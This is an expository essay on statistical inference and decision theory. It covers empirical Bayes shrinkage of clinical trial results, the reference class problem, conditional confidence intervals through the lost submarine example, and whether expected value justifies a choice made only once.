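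*Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions* (2023) notes that Frank Dyson credited a formula of this kind to the astronomer Arthur Eddington in 1926. It also explains that such formulas have a practical advantage because statisticians can estimate the distribution of the observations much faster than the prior that produced it. Geneticists use Tweedie's formula to correct exaggerated estimates for the genetic variants with the most striking results, as described in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*.

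*Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) describes empirical Bayes as nearly matching the ideal Bayes rule without specifying a prior. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that Tweedie's formula gives a posterior mean only if the density f arises from some genuine prior, which an estimated f may not. For both formulas, a true posterior mean can never fall as the observation rises, so no prior could produce the drop from 4.67 to zero in the last row of the table. Estimating the prior itself avoids such results, but the statistician must then decide what form the prior may take. The 2026 paper describes the choice between two common forms, a set of separate points and a smooth heavy-tailed curve, as substantive, with measurable consequences.

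### One clinical trial and thousands of earlier ones

Medicine has an unusually large collection of comparable cases. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) took the main result of each of 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They divided each estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value, which equals the trial's signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) plus normal noise with variance 1. A mixture of four normal curves centred on zero fitted the z-values, so they could remove the noise by subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve. This left a distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios, which can serve as the prior for a new trial. With so many trials, they could safely ignore the uncertainty in this prior.

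van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used 23,551 of these trials to make a table for interpreting a single result. A P value is the probability that a treatment with no effect would produce an estimate at least as far from zero, in either direction. The second column below gives the median ratio of the estimated effect to the true one, and the last gives the chance that an identical new trial would have a P value below 0.05 and an effect in the same direction.

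| P value | Median exaggeration | Coverage of the 95% confidence interval | Direction correct | Successful repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.67 | 97% | 79% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 94% | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 87% | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 | 89% | 100% | 86% |

These exaggerations arise because most trials are too small for the effects they study. Researchers usually plan for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, but the median chance of detecting the actual effect was 13%.

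We can also apply the prior from the Cochrane trials to the blood pressure drug whose estimated effect was one standard error above zero. This prior lowers the probability that the drug works from 84% under a flat prior to 76%, and shrinks the estimate by 45%. The normal prior that Yao and Gelman suggested gave almost the same result.

Differences in patients and procedures add a second kind of uncertainty, because they make a drug's effect vary between trials. A single trial cannot show how much it varies, just as one reading cannot show a scale's standard deviation. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) estimated this variation from 18,368 trials grouped into 1,635 sets, each of which tested one treatment repeatedly. In their example, a trial has an estimated effect of 0.7, in standard deviations of the outcome, and a standard error of 0.7. Their prior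 lowers the estimate to 0.24 for the effect in that trial and 0.17 for the average effect across similar trials. These effects have a 72% and 67% probability of being positive, respectively.

They then simulated a copy of the database in which they knew every true effect. When the raw result of one trial was used to estimate the average effect across similar trials, its mean squared error was 0.28, and its 95% confidence interval covered that average only 82% of the time, or 63% among statistically significant trials. The Bayesian estimate had an error of 0.12, and its intervals had 93% coverage, or 94% among significant trials. A simulation built from the fitted distributions favours a prior based on them, so they also compared each trial in the real data with the other trials of the same treatment. The reduction in squared error was similar, at 0.19 compared with 0.16 in the simulation.

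The prior would still be wrong if unimpressive trials were missing from the database. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) adjusts for selective reporting and finds the Cochrane trials consistent with no selective reporting or a limited amount of it. The adjustment typically makes the intervals much wider, partly because it discards many of the trials.

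### Unusual cases

Shrinkage can lower the total error while raising the error for some individuals. Efron and Morris warn that the risk for one of k quantities can be up to about k/4 times the risk of using its raw reading. For the 18 baseball players, the worst case was 4.6 times. Clemente's shrunken estimate missed by 56 thousandths, slightly more than his raw average, which missed by 54. Anyone who followed baseball would have known from earlier seasons that he was an unusually good hitter.

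They suggest a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from the raw reading. With a cap of 0.68 standard deviations, the worst possible risk falls from 4.6 times to 1.52 times that of the raw reading, while the estimator keeps 80% of the theoretical saving in total risk. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, very close to his later average of .346. But because the formula could not distinguish an exceptional player from an unlucky one, the cap also preserved more of Thurman Munson's unlucky start, lowering his estimate from .244 to .218, further from the .316 he went on to bat.

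*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates trials in which a drug works for most subgroups of patients but not for one. For that subgroup, one family of shrinkage methods had a typical error of 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.20 without shrinkage, because shrinkage made the drug look somewhat effective. But researchers would not know which subgroup this was, and might worry about whichever had the worst result. Without shrinkage, the worst-looking subgroup was actually the one without a benefit in only 51% of the simulated trials, and the typical error for the worst-looking subgroup was 0.40. Shrinkage reduced that error to between 0.23 and 0.27.

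### Choosing the comparison cases

Every case belongs to many classes, and the statistics usually differ between them. A new drug trial, for example, is a medical trial, a trial of a blood pressure drug, and a trial run by a particular company. Choosing which class to take the probabilities from is called the reference class problem.

The choice of which trials to learn the prior from can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a trial estimates that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, with a z-value of 1.96. The prior from all the Cochrane trials reduces this to 6.3 points. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) uses a narrower class, 178 late-stage trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. These treatments had usually shown promise in earlier trials, and the prior based on them reduces the same estimate only to 8.7 points.

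The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrow class is more relevant but contains fewer cases from which to learn the prior. For the intelligence test, a prior from a very large general population gives a mean squared error of 69. Suppose a child belongs to a special class whose true scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 instead of 15. If the psychologist estimates both the mean and the spread from the class's own scores, the mean squared error is 74 with five children and 68 with six, so the narrow class is better once it has six. This comparison requires knowing how much the true scores vary within each class, which is hard to judge from five or six scores.

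A hierarchical model avoids an all-or-nothing choice by placing narrow classes inside wider ones. The estimate for a blood pressure trial can then draw most on trials of the same drug, less on those of similar drugs, and least on the rest of medicine, in proportions that depend on how much each group varies. Someone must still decide how to group the trials. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, recommend comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them before shrinking the estimates, since large differences between groups can make the results misleading. That check can reveal a poor collection of cases, but it provides little evidence about whether a new case with one observation belongs in it.

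Many Bayesians treat membership of a class as a judgement about what one knows. Van Zwet and colleagues regard a trial as exchangeable with the database if there is no reason beforehand to expect its statistical properties to differ from those of a trial picked at random. Someone who knows the disease, the drug and the sponsor usually has such a reason. They can either ignore it and accept an answer for a typical trial, or build a prior from studies of that subject.

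van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expect objections from both schools. A frequentist may prefer to imagine endless repetitions of the same trial, and a Bayesian may want a more specific prior than a broad average. They offer the database as a starting point for comparison. If further information about a trial is encouraging, the database's probability of success serves as a lower bound, and if it is discouraging, as an upper bound. A user then needs to know only the direction in which the trial differs from a typical one.

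### Events without close precedents

The fewer similar studies there are, the more the prior influences how far to shrink the estimate. Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman note that with two studies of a treatment, the amount of shrinkage depends much more on the reference class than on the difference between the two results. With no studies, the posterior is the prior, which contains only what is known about that general kind of problem.

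Suppose someone wants to predict how long the first settlement on Mars would last. Antarctic research stations, crewed space stations and early overseas colonies all resemble it in some respects, but they lasted for very different lengths of time. Nobody has observed a settlement on Mars, so no data can show which class is the best guide. A forecaster can still do a sensitivity analysis, using one prior from each class.

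Breaking the event into parts may help, because the parts often have precedents even when the whole does not. Engineers have failure records for air recyclers, power supplies and rockets. Combining these records requires assumptions about whether the failures are independent, and the settlement might fail in a way that none of them include. The prior for such failures still has to come from judgement, and seeing one settlement succeed or fail would do little to correct it.

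## Average guarantees and the case at hand

A confidence level, like the success rate of past drug trials, describes a class of cases, here all the samples the statistician might have observed. An interval can have exactly 95% coverage over this class, without any large-sample approximation, even when the observed sample is plainly one of the less informative ones. The statistician must then decide which unobserved samples to average over, which is another reference class problem.

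### Two scales and a coin toss

Cox (1958) gave a simple example in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. A coin toss selects one of two normal distributions with the same mean but very different variances, such as measurements from a precise instrument and a poor one. A researcher who knows which distribution the toss selected takes a single observation from it.

Suppose the post office has a second scale, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 grams instead of 2. The clerk tosses a coin to choose a scale and weighs the parcel once. Before the toss, using the reading as the estimate has a mean squared error of (4 + 400)/2 = 202, which corresponds to a typical error of 14.2 grams. This is the correct average over both scales, but it is seven times too large for the good scale and 29% too small for the poor one. When the clerk reads the weight, he already knows which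 scale he used.

Intervals have the same problem. The usual 95% interval extends 3.9 grams either side of a reading from the good scale and 39.2 grams from the poor one. If the clerk only needs 95% coverage averaged over the two scales, he can reduce the average width by 10% by using margins of 5.4 and 33.5 grams instead. Coverage is then 99.4% with the good scale and 90.6% with the poor one. A clerk who had just used the poor scale could truthfully say that his procedure has 95% coverage, although its intervals miss the true weight almost one time in ten with that scale.

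Cox made this point by testing whether the mean is zero, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. The ordinary test raises an alarm when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument used. But the best thresholds for detecting a mean about as large as the poor instrument's standard deviation are about 1.28 standard deviations for the poor instrument and 5 for the precise one. The false alarm rate is then about 10% with the poor instrument and almost zero with the precise one, so it still averages 5%, and the overall chance of detecting such a mean rises from 63% to 69%.

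Cox accepted the second test for anyone who wants a rule with those long-run properties, though he doubted that wanting one was sensible. He called the test "surely no good" for learning from the data at hand. The fact that the coin might have selected a better instrument does not make a reading from the poor one stronger evidence.

His remedy was to average only over samples that match the observed one in every feature that provides no information about the parameter. The result of the coin toss is one such feature, since its probabilities are the same whatever the parcel weighs. R. A. Fisher had called such a feature an ancillary statistic. Conditioning on it means calculating error rates only among samples that share its observed value.

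Conditioning can matter even with one instrument and one reading. Cox considers an observation x between −1/2 and 1/2 with density 1 + 2θx, where θ is between −1 and 1. If θ is zero, all values are equally likely, and if θ is positive, high values are more likely. If x is 0.49, an ordinary test gives a P value of 0.01, because only 1% of observations would be as high if θ were zero. Yet the observation is less than twice as likely under θ = 1, the best-fitting value, as under θ = 0. The distance of x from zero is ancillary, because it has the same distribution for every θ. Given that distance, 0.49 and −0.49 would be equally likely if θ were zero, so the P value becomes 1/2. Cox thought this result curious but reasonable.

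### The lost submarine

In Cox's example the coin shows which instrument is in use, but sometimes the observations themselves show how precise they are. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) describes a 10-metre submersible that has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. Two bubbles rise from the craft, each equally likely to come from any point along its length. The unknown parameter θ is the position of the hatch, and the two bubbles are the observations, so n = 2.

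Neither bubble can surface more than 5 metres from the hatch, so if the bubbles are d metres apart, the hatch must lie within 5 − d/2 metres of their midpoint. Bubbles 9 metres apart come from opposite ends of the craft and narrow the hatch's position to a one-metre range, while bubbles half a metre apart leave a range of 9.5 metres. The likelihood is the same at every possible position, because a bubble is equally likely to come from any part of the craft.

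Four statisticians on the ship each propose a 50% confidence interval centred on the midpoint. The first always extends 1.46 metres to either side, because the midpoint falls within that distance of the hatch half the time. The second runs from one bubble to the other. It has 50% coverage because the bubbles are equally likely to come from the same side of the hatch or from opposite sides. The third removes any impossible positions from the second, and it also follows from a theory of most powerful tests. The fourth is the central half of the possible positions, which is the Bayesian credible interval from a flat prior.

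Given the spacing d, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 metres of the hatch. An interval's chance of containing the hatch is therefore its margin divided by 5 − d/2, capped at 100%.

| Interval | Margin either side of the midpoint (metres) | Chance at d = 0.01 | d = 0.5 | d = 5 | d = 9 | Average length (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 1.46 | 29% | 31% | 59% | 100% | 2.93 |
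| Bubble to bubble | d/2 | 0.1% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 3.33 |
| Trimmed | d/2 or 5 − d/2, whichever is smaller | 0.1% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 2.50 |
| Flat prior | half of 5 − d/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.33 |

All four intervals have exactly 50% coverage over all possible pairs of bubbles. The bubble-to-bubble interval always contains the hatch when the bubbles are at least 5 metres apart, which is true of a quarter of pairs. It also contains the hatch for a third of the remaining pairs, or another quarter of the total. A spacing of a centimetre or less is very rare, but about one pair in ten is less than half a metre apart.

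The bubble-to-bubble interval is also widest when the rescuers know most about where the hatch is. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the interval is 9 metres long, although only one metre of it could contain the hatch. When they are half a metre apart, the interval almost certainly misses the hatch. The trimmed interval can be the same for two very different samples. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give an interval from 1 to 1.5, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6. The chance that it contains the hatch is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

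The rescuers would contradict themselves if they read each confidence level as the probability that the interval contains the hatch. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the trimmed interval lies inside the fixed-width one, which lies inside the flat-prior one. If all three had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, there would be no chance of it being in the parts of the longer intervals outside the shortest, although it could easily be there. Coverage alone guarantees even less than these examples suggest, since Morey and colleagues construct another 50% procedure that reports the whole ocean if the first bubble has the larger coordinate, and otherwise a single point beneath the ship.

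The problem remains with a few more observations. Rohde (2007) takes five observations from a uniform distribution of width 1 and uses the interval from the smallest to the largest, which has 93.75% coverage for the centre. If the observations run from 0.01 to 0.99, the centre must lie between 0.49 and 0.51, so the interval is 49 times as long as it needs to be. With a hundred bubbles from the submersible, the possible positions would span only about 20 centimetres on average, and the choice of interval would no longer matter to the rescuers.

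Morey and colleagues find a similar fault in an interval that psychologists use in practice to estimate the share of variation in an outcome that group differences explain. In their example, three groups of ten people have unusually similar averages. The 68% interval runs from 0 to 0.01, and if the averages were very slightly closer, it would contain only zero. The likelihood still allows much larger values, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the narrow interval that the experiment was extremely precise.

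### Neyman's rule of behaviour

When Neyman presented an early version of his theory in 1934, the statistician A. L. Bowley wondered whether this "confidence" was a "confidence trick". He wanted the probability that the parameter lay within the particular limits calculated, and he did not think Neyman had supplied it.

In a 1941 paper that Morey and colleagues quote, Neyman denied that users should conclude, or even believe, that the interval contains the parameter. He held that they "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that it does, and that the reasoning ends once the statistician has derived the procedure. His earlier *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* compared the statistician to a casino owner who arranges the games so that the house wins a fixed share of them whatever the gamblers bet on. Once the roulette ball has stopped, knowing where it landed doesn't help the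 owner guess how people have bet.

This answers the charge of contradiction, since Neyman never assigned 50% to a particular interval. But the casino comparison leaves out the distance between the bubbles. The rescuers can measure it and tell when the interval is likely to miss the hatch, whereas a casino owner can't tell which games the house is likely to lose. If the rescuers behave as though the hatch is between two bubbles half a metre apart, they will be wrong in 95% of such cases.

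All four intervals have the required coverage, so Neyman's theory ranks them by how often they contain wrong values of the parameter. By this standard the trimmed interval is the best. For example, it contains a point 2 metres from the hatch 30% of the time, while the flat-prior interval contains that point 39% of the time. Welch (1939) made this comparison for the same statistical model in *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location*. According to Morey and colleagues, he concluded that the flat-prior method was "not the best way of constructing confidence limits". Frequentist theory therefore ranks the trimmed interval above the flat-prior interval, even though the trimmed interval has a 5% chance of containing the hatch when the bubbles are half a metre apart and the flat-prior interval always has a 50% chance.

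### Bets against confidence intervals

Fisher thought that a probability statement was sound only if nobody could recognize a subset of cases in which a different probability held. According to Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, he relied largely on intuition to find such subsets. In *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (1959), Buehler turned the idea into a formal test that can be thought of as a series of bets.

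Suppose a statistician offers fair odds on an interval with stated coverage γ. An opponent sees the data but not the parameter, and chooses when to bet. The opponent looks for a set of samples A and a positive number ε such that

P(the interval contains θ, given a sample in A) ≤ γ − ε for every θ

Statisticians call A a relevant subset. The opponent can bet against the interval whenever the sample falls in A and gain on average whatever the value of θ, without needing a prior. A set in which coverage is at least γ + ε for every θ is also relevant, and there the opponent bets in favour of the interval.

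For the bubble-to-bubble interval, the set of pairs less than 3.33 metres apart is relevant. These make up 56% of all pairs, and only 20% of their intervals contain the hatch. An opponent who stakes £1 at even odds against each of these intervals gains 60p a bet on average. At wider spacings, 87.5% of the intervals contain the hatch, so the opponent can bet on them instead and gain an average of 75p a bet. Neither strategy makes a profit on average against the flat-prior interval, which has a 50% chance of containing the hatch at every spacing.

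The clerk's interval for a single parcel, 103 ± 3.9 grams, also withstands such bets. Casella cites a proof by G. K. Robinson that covers any single observation with a known error distribution and a fixed margin. An opponent could bet against the interval whenever the reading is above 110 grams. This bet always wins if the parcel weighs 100 grams but almost always loses if it weighs 120. Without some idea of the weight, the opponent has no reason to expect a profit. An opponent with a sound prior does have an advantage. In the intelligence test example, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 130 contained only 89% of the posterior probability.

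The relevant subsets of Student's interval all have coverage above the stated level. L. D. Brown proved in 1967 that when the sample average is close enough to zero, relative to the sample standard deviation, coverage exceeds the stated level by at least a fixed amount for every mean and variance. Robinson later showed that no bet against Student's interval has a guaranteed advantage. For most users, excess coverage is less worrying than coverage below the stated level.

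Credible intervals from a proper prior have no relevant subsets, but they can still be inaccurate. Even a psychologist with a badly mistaken prior satisfies Buehler's criterion, because an opponent could profit from the intervals' uneven coverage only by knowing which kind of person was taking the psychologist's test. The criterion can therefore show that a statistician has ignored information in the data, but not that the prior is false.

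The bets also depend on repetition. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) illustrates this with an unknown whole number θ and two observations, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger contains θ in 7/9 of repetitions. If the observations are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both are 3, the interval is the single number 3, and the chance that it is right is 1/3.

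Suppose a statistician still gives a probability of 7/9 to θ being 3 after seeing two threes. An opponent who sells him a ticket for 78p that pays £1 if θ is 3 will profit in the long run. On this occasion, however, θ may well be 3, and the opponent would then lose 22p. The statistician is also consistent, as long as he gives a probability of 2/9 to θ being some other number.

Pawitan and colleagues strengthen the argument by adding a betting market of well-informed people, who would price the same ticket at 33p. The opponent can buy one there, sell it to the statistician for 78p, and keep about 44p whatever θ turns out to be, so one sample is enough to exploit the statistician. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) sets a similar standard without requiring a market. Someone may be 95% certain of a particular 95% interval only if odds of 19 to 1 would be roughly fair given the available information.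 Rescuers at sea have no market and no series of bets, but if they ignore the spacing, they still discard information they already have.

### Conditioning on the spacing

A frequentist can use that information by conditioning on the spacing, as Cox did with the coin toss. The spacing is ancillary because its distribution is the same wherever the hatch is. A 50% interval should then have 50% coverage at every spacing, and only the flat-prior interval does among the four intervals.

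That interval's 50% now has a frequentist meaning, because among repeated pairs with the observed spacing, half the intervals contain the true location. The agreement follows from a 1934 result of Fisher's, which Pawitan and colleagues recount. For any distribution of known shape and unknown location, and any number of observations, conditioning on all the differences between the observations gives the same intervals as a flat prior.

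The two approaches differ again once the rescuers know more about where the craft is. If a last radio message suggests that it is near the northern end of the possible positions, a Bayesian will move the interval north. The original interval's conditional coverage remains 50%, because it holds for each fixed position of the hatch, but most people who had heard the message would no longer give that interval even odds of containing the hatch.

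Conditioning here gives a longer interval on average, 3.33 metres for the flat-prior interval compared with 2.50 for the trimmed one. Similarly, the conditional test in Cox's example detects fewer real effects than the unconditional one. The statistician must also choose what to condition on. Cox assumed that there was only one best way to divide the data, but some problems have several ancillary statistics, and conditional coverage may depend on which one the statistician uses.

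Conditioning on an ancillary statistic can leave no randomness, as in an example from D. Basu. A thermometer always reads too high, by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 degree. It reads 1.9 degrees, so the temperature is between 0.9 and 1.9. The digits after the decimal point are ancillary, because every fraction is equally likely at any temperature. But once the temperature and the fraction are fixed, only one reading is possible. The conditional coverage of any interval is then either 100% or zero, depending on the unknown temperature, so it is no use to someone who wants only a conditional error rate. Pawitan and colleagues do not find this troubling, because the likelihood is still the same for all temperatures from 0.9 to 1.9. Their approach assigns 90% confidence to the range from 1.0 to 1.9, which is also the coverage of the procedure without conditioning.

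A single normal reading from a known scale has no ancillary part. Once the clerk has taken account of which scale he used, he has nothing else to condition on, so the choice does not arise.

### One attempt at the hatch

The rescuers need a single place to drop the line, which an interval does not provide. Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, recommends the midpoint unless there is a specific reason to favour some positions beforehand. The midpoint has the smallest expected distance from the hatch, and the rescuers would choose it whichever interval a statistician quoted. Replication Index's *Statistics Wars and Submarines*, a blog post defending confidence intervals, makes the same objection to the example. It also argues, reasonably, that using a long-run frequency for a single case is no fallacy when there is no other relevant information, but here the spacing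 is relevant.

Suppose the line has to land within half a metre of the hatch. Aiming at the midpoint succeeds 19% of the time, averaged over all bubble spacings. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the chance is only 11%, and if they are 9 metres apart, success is certain. Some other targets have the same 11% chance at the half-metre spacing, because the hatch is equally likely to be at any possible position. But the midpoint is the only target that does at least as well as every other at every tolerance.

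Precision does not change the best target, but it would affect whether the rescuers should wait. With bubbles 9 metres apart, they should drop the line at once. With bubbles half a metre apart, waiting for a third would raise their chance of success from 11% to 19% on average, if the crew had enough air. A team that relied on the overall figure of 19% would see no difference between these situations.

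### Planning a search

Almudevar then supposes that the rescuers can search a whole stretch of the line, with effort proportional to its length. They want a 50% chance of success overall, with the shortest possible search on average. The four intervals all achieve 50%, but the best plan is instead to search every possible position when the bubbles are at least 2.93 metres apart, and otherwise not to search at all.

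Half of all pairs are at least 2.93 metres apart, and a full search always succeeds, so the plan succeeds half the time. Its average length is 2.36 metres, shorter than any of the four intervals. The possible positions cover 10 − d metres, so each metre searched has a 1/(10 − d) chance of containing the hatch, which rises as the bubbles get farther apart. A planner can therefore keep shortening the average search by moving effort from narrow spacings to wide ones, until the wide ones get a full search and the narrow ones get none.

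If instead the length of the search matters only when it succeeds, because a trapped crew is waiting, Almudevar finds that the best confidence interval is the fixed-width one with impossible positions removed. He regards the variety of confidence intervals as an advantage because the best one depends on the purpose.

The plan for the shortest average search would suit an organization with many submarines to find and limited resources. With 1,000 lost submarines and about 2,357 metres of searching in total, the plan would rescue 500 crews. Searching the same fraction of the possible positions for each submarine would use the same total length and rescue about 354.

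If a crew's bubbles surface 2 metres apart, an 8-metre search is certain to find the hatch, but under the plan no one searches for them. Skipping that search does not help rescue anyone else. The plan's overall success rate of 50% is an average over spacings where rescue is certain and spacings where failure is certain.

The conflict arises because the 50% requirement applies only to the average over spacings, so success at one spacing can make up for failure at another. Cox's more powerful test uses a 5% limit on false alarms in the same way. If the rescuers only wanted the smallest average loss, there would be no conflict. They could find the best rule by minimizing the expected loss at each spacing separately, so the same rule would be best on average and best for the bubbles they saw. The midpoint is one such rule.

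The 50% target also implies how much searching a rescue is worth. A full search covers 10 − d metres and always succeeds, so it is worthwhile if the rescuers value success more than they mind searching that distance. A cut-off at 2.93 metres is right for rescuers who think success is worth exactly 7.07 metres of searching. Anyone willing to search 10 metres of seabed to save a crew should search all the possible positions, however close together the bubbles are.

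## Whether expected value applies to a choice made once

An organization searching for a thousand lost submarines can justify the plan with the shortest average search by its total search time. A team searching for one submarine has no total over many searches to justify that plan, and it will either reach the crew or not. Knowing every probability exactly doesn't solve this problem, just as it doesn't for the single bet on a bent coin.

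The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of £100 has an expected value of £50, although anyone who takes it will receive either £100 or nothing. One defence of choosing by expected value is based on what happens over many choices, and another is based on consistency among a person's preferences.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

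The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce posed the problem in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878). A man must draw one card from either of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery, and he will never draw again. Peirce thought it folly to deny that the man should choose the first pack, but his own account of probability made this hard to explain. On that account, 25/26 is how often a kind of inference turns out to be right. A single draw is just red or black, and if the man draws the black card from the first pack, he gets no later draws in which the same choice could succeed.

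Considering all the risks that one person takes in a lifetime doesn't help either. Peirce observed that death makes their number finite, which leaves the average result uncertain. He concluded that people can be fully logical only if they care about more than their own fate. Someone who identifies with an unlimited community, whose members will go on facing such choices, has a reason to follow the rule that succeeds 25 times in 26. In Peirce's words, "logic is rooted in the social principle". His conclusion seems wrong about the man with the cards, who would surely choose the first pack for his own sake, and would be just as sensible to do so if he were the last person alive.

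The man can justify his choice without appealing to a community or an average. Suppose the cards in each pack are numbered from 1 to 26, starting with the red ones. The first pack is red from 1 to 25, and the second is red only at 1. He is equally likely to draw any number, and at every number the first pack gives a result at least as good as the second. This is an example of stochastic dominance, which Tarsney (2019) discusses in *Exceeding Expectations*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level. Almost every theory of rational choice rules out dominated options.

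But the principle settles few choices. If the single red card in the second pack brought a larger prize than a red card in the first, neither pack would dominate. The man would then have to weigh the larger prize against the lower chance of winning it, and expected value is one way to do that.

### Whether a single draw has a probability

The numbering argument assumes that the man's one draw has a probability. Richard von Mises, in *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, denied that single events have probabilities. He defined probability as the limit of an outcome's relative frequency in an endless sequence of trials, so a coin's probability of heads belongs to the sequence and not to any one toss. Likewise, a death rate in life insurance describes a large class of insured men, and he thought it meaningless to speak of the probability that a particular one of them will die. By this standard,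 a patient can know how often an operation causes brain damage, but it is meaningless to ask how probable that is in her own case.

Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, replies that people always apply probabilities to single cases. The patient decides only once whether to take the risk. Predictions about long sequences also apply probability to a single case, because each sequence happens once. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of falling outside the range from 48% to 52%. A frequentist who is confident that it will fall inside is relying on a small probability for one run of 10,000 tosses, just as someone who is confident that Alice will not win the lottery with her one ticket is relying on a small probability for one draw.

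Appleby also argues that frequentists need single-case probabilities to describe their own experiments. They can learn a coin's probability from repeated tosses only if it stays the same throughout, which requires each toss to have a probability. Von Mises's definition answers this with a condition on sequences alone, requiring the frequency to be the same in every subsequence that someone could select without knowing the results. That does not help the patient, who has to act on a number that describes other people.

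Appleby concludes that a probability describes what someone can reasonably expect. Even if Alice wins, she could not reasonably have expected to win with one ticket in a million. In this sense, the man with the cards can be 96% confident of drawing red from the first pack. But knowing how confident to be in each outcome is not enough to decide how to weigh a small chance of a large benefit against a large chance of a small one.

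### The long-run argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the traditional case for expected value. If someone accepts the same gamble many times, the law of large numbers makes the average gain per gamble likely to be close to the expected value, so always choosing the option with the highest expected value is likely to earn the most.

The encyclopedia also gives several objections. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and never twice in the same circumstances. Outcomes may not be independent, since one failed course of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria and make the next course more likely to fail. Prizes may be worth less to someone who has already won others. And under the law of large numbers, the average will only probably be close to the expected value, so a person who trusts the law is still relying on a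 probability for a single case, their own series of gambles.

A further objection is that the law of large numbers describes a limit, and a person makes only finitely many decisions. In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Schwarz gives an example that parallels the estimator that keeps answering 42. Someone who chooses the worst option in each of their first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions, and the best one from then on, still earns the best possible average in the limit.

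Schwarz repairs the argument by replacing the limit with a finite series of decisions, which need not resemble one another. Let Uᵢ be the result of the i-th decision under some fixed strategy, and let T be the sum of the n results. The mean of T is the sum of the separate means. If the results are independent, the variance of T is the sum of the separate variances, and if no single decision has stakes that far outweigh the others, T is roughly normal. Schwarz infers that T will probably be close to its mean, and therefore that the best strategy is to choose the option with the highest mean in every decision.

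Totals do not converge as averages do. If a gambler wins or loses £1 on each of 10,000 fair tosses, the average result per toss has a standard deviation of one penny, but the total, which is what the gambler takes home, has a standard deviation of £100. As the number of tosses grows, the average tends to get closer to zero and the total tends to get further from it.

The repaired argument still holds after this correction, because it only requires one strategy to finish ahead of another. If a strategy has an expected advantage of d per decision, and the difference in results has a standard deviation of s, then after n decisions its lead averages nd, with a standard deviation of s√n. The lead grows faster than its uncertainty, so the chance of being behind is roughly the normal probability Φ(−d√n/s). This chance is small only when n is large compared with (s/d)². For a single decision, the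 argument gives little reason to expect the strategy to finish ahead unless d is large compared with s.

Schwarz also assumes that earlier results do not affect which choices come later. In his example of what can go wrong, a gambler starts with £1 and may stake everything on each toss of a fair coin, getting back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each bet raises the expected amount by half, so someone who maximizes expected money always accepts. After 20 tosses the expected amount is £3,325, but the gambler has a less than one in a million chance of having £3.5 billion and otherwise has nothing. A gambler who staked only a quarter of their money each time would typically turn £1 into about £360 after 100 tosses.

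Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with start-up companies. Each has a 20% chance of repaying an investment tenfold, and otherwise the investor loses it all. An investor who puts all her money into one company after another has about a one in ten million chance of having any left after ten rounds. But if she receives and invests a new £100,000 every year and never reinvests her profits, she has an 89% chance of ending the decade with at least as much as if she had saved the money at zero interest. The companies are equally risky in both cases, but in the second a failure does not stop her from investing again.

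### One bet or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered an MIT colleague a bet on a coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he was then "virtually sure to come out ahead". According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 0.04% chance of a net loss. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has written that no sane person would reject the hundred bets.

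In a 1963 paper, Samuelson called his colleague's reasoning a fallacy. More bets make a loss less likely but also increase the largest possible loss, which reaches $10,000 after a hundred. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much a person prefers it. Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility must refuse the hundred bets if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the first 99 could produce, from $9,900 below their present wealth to $19,800 above it.

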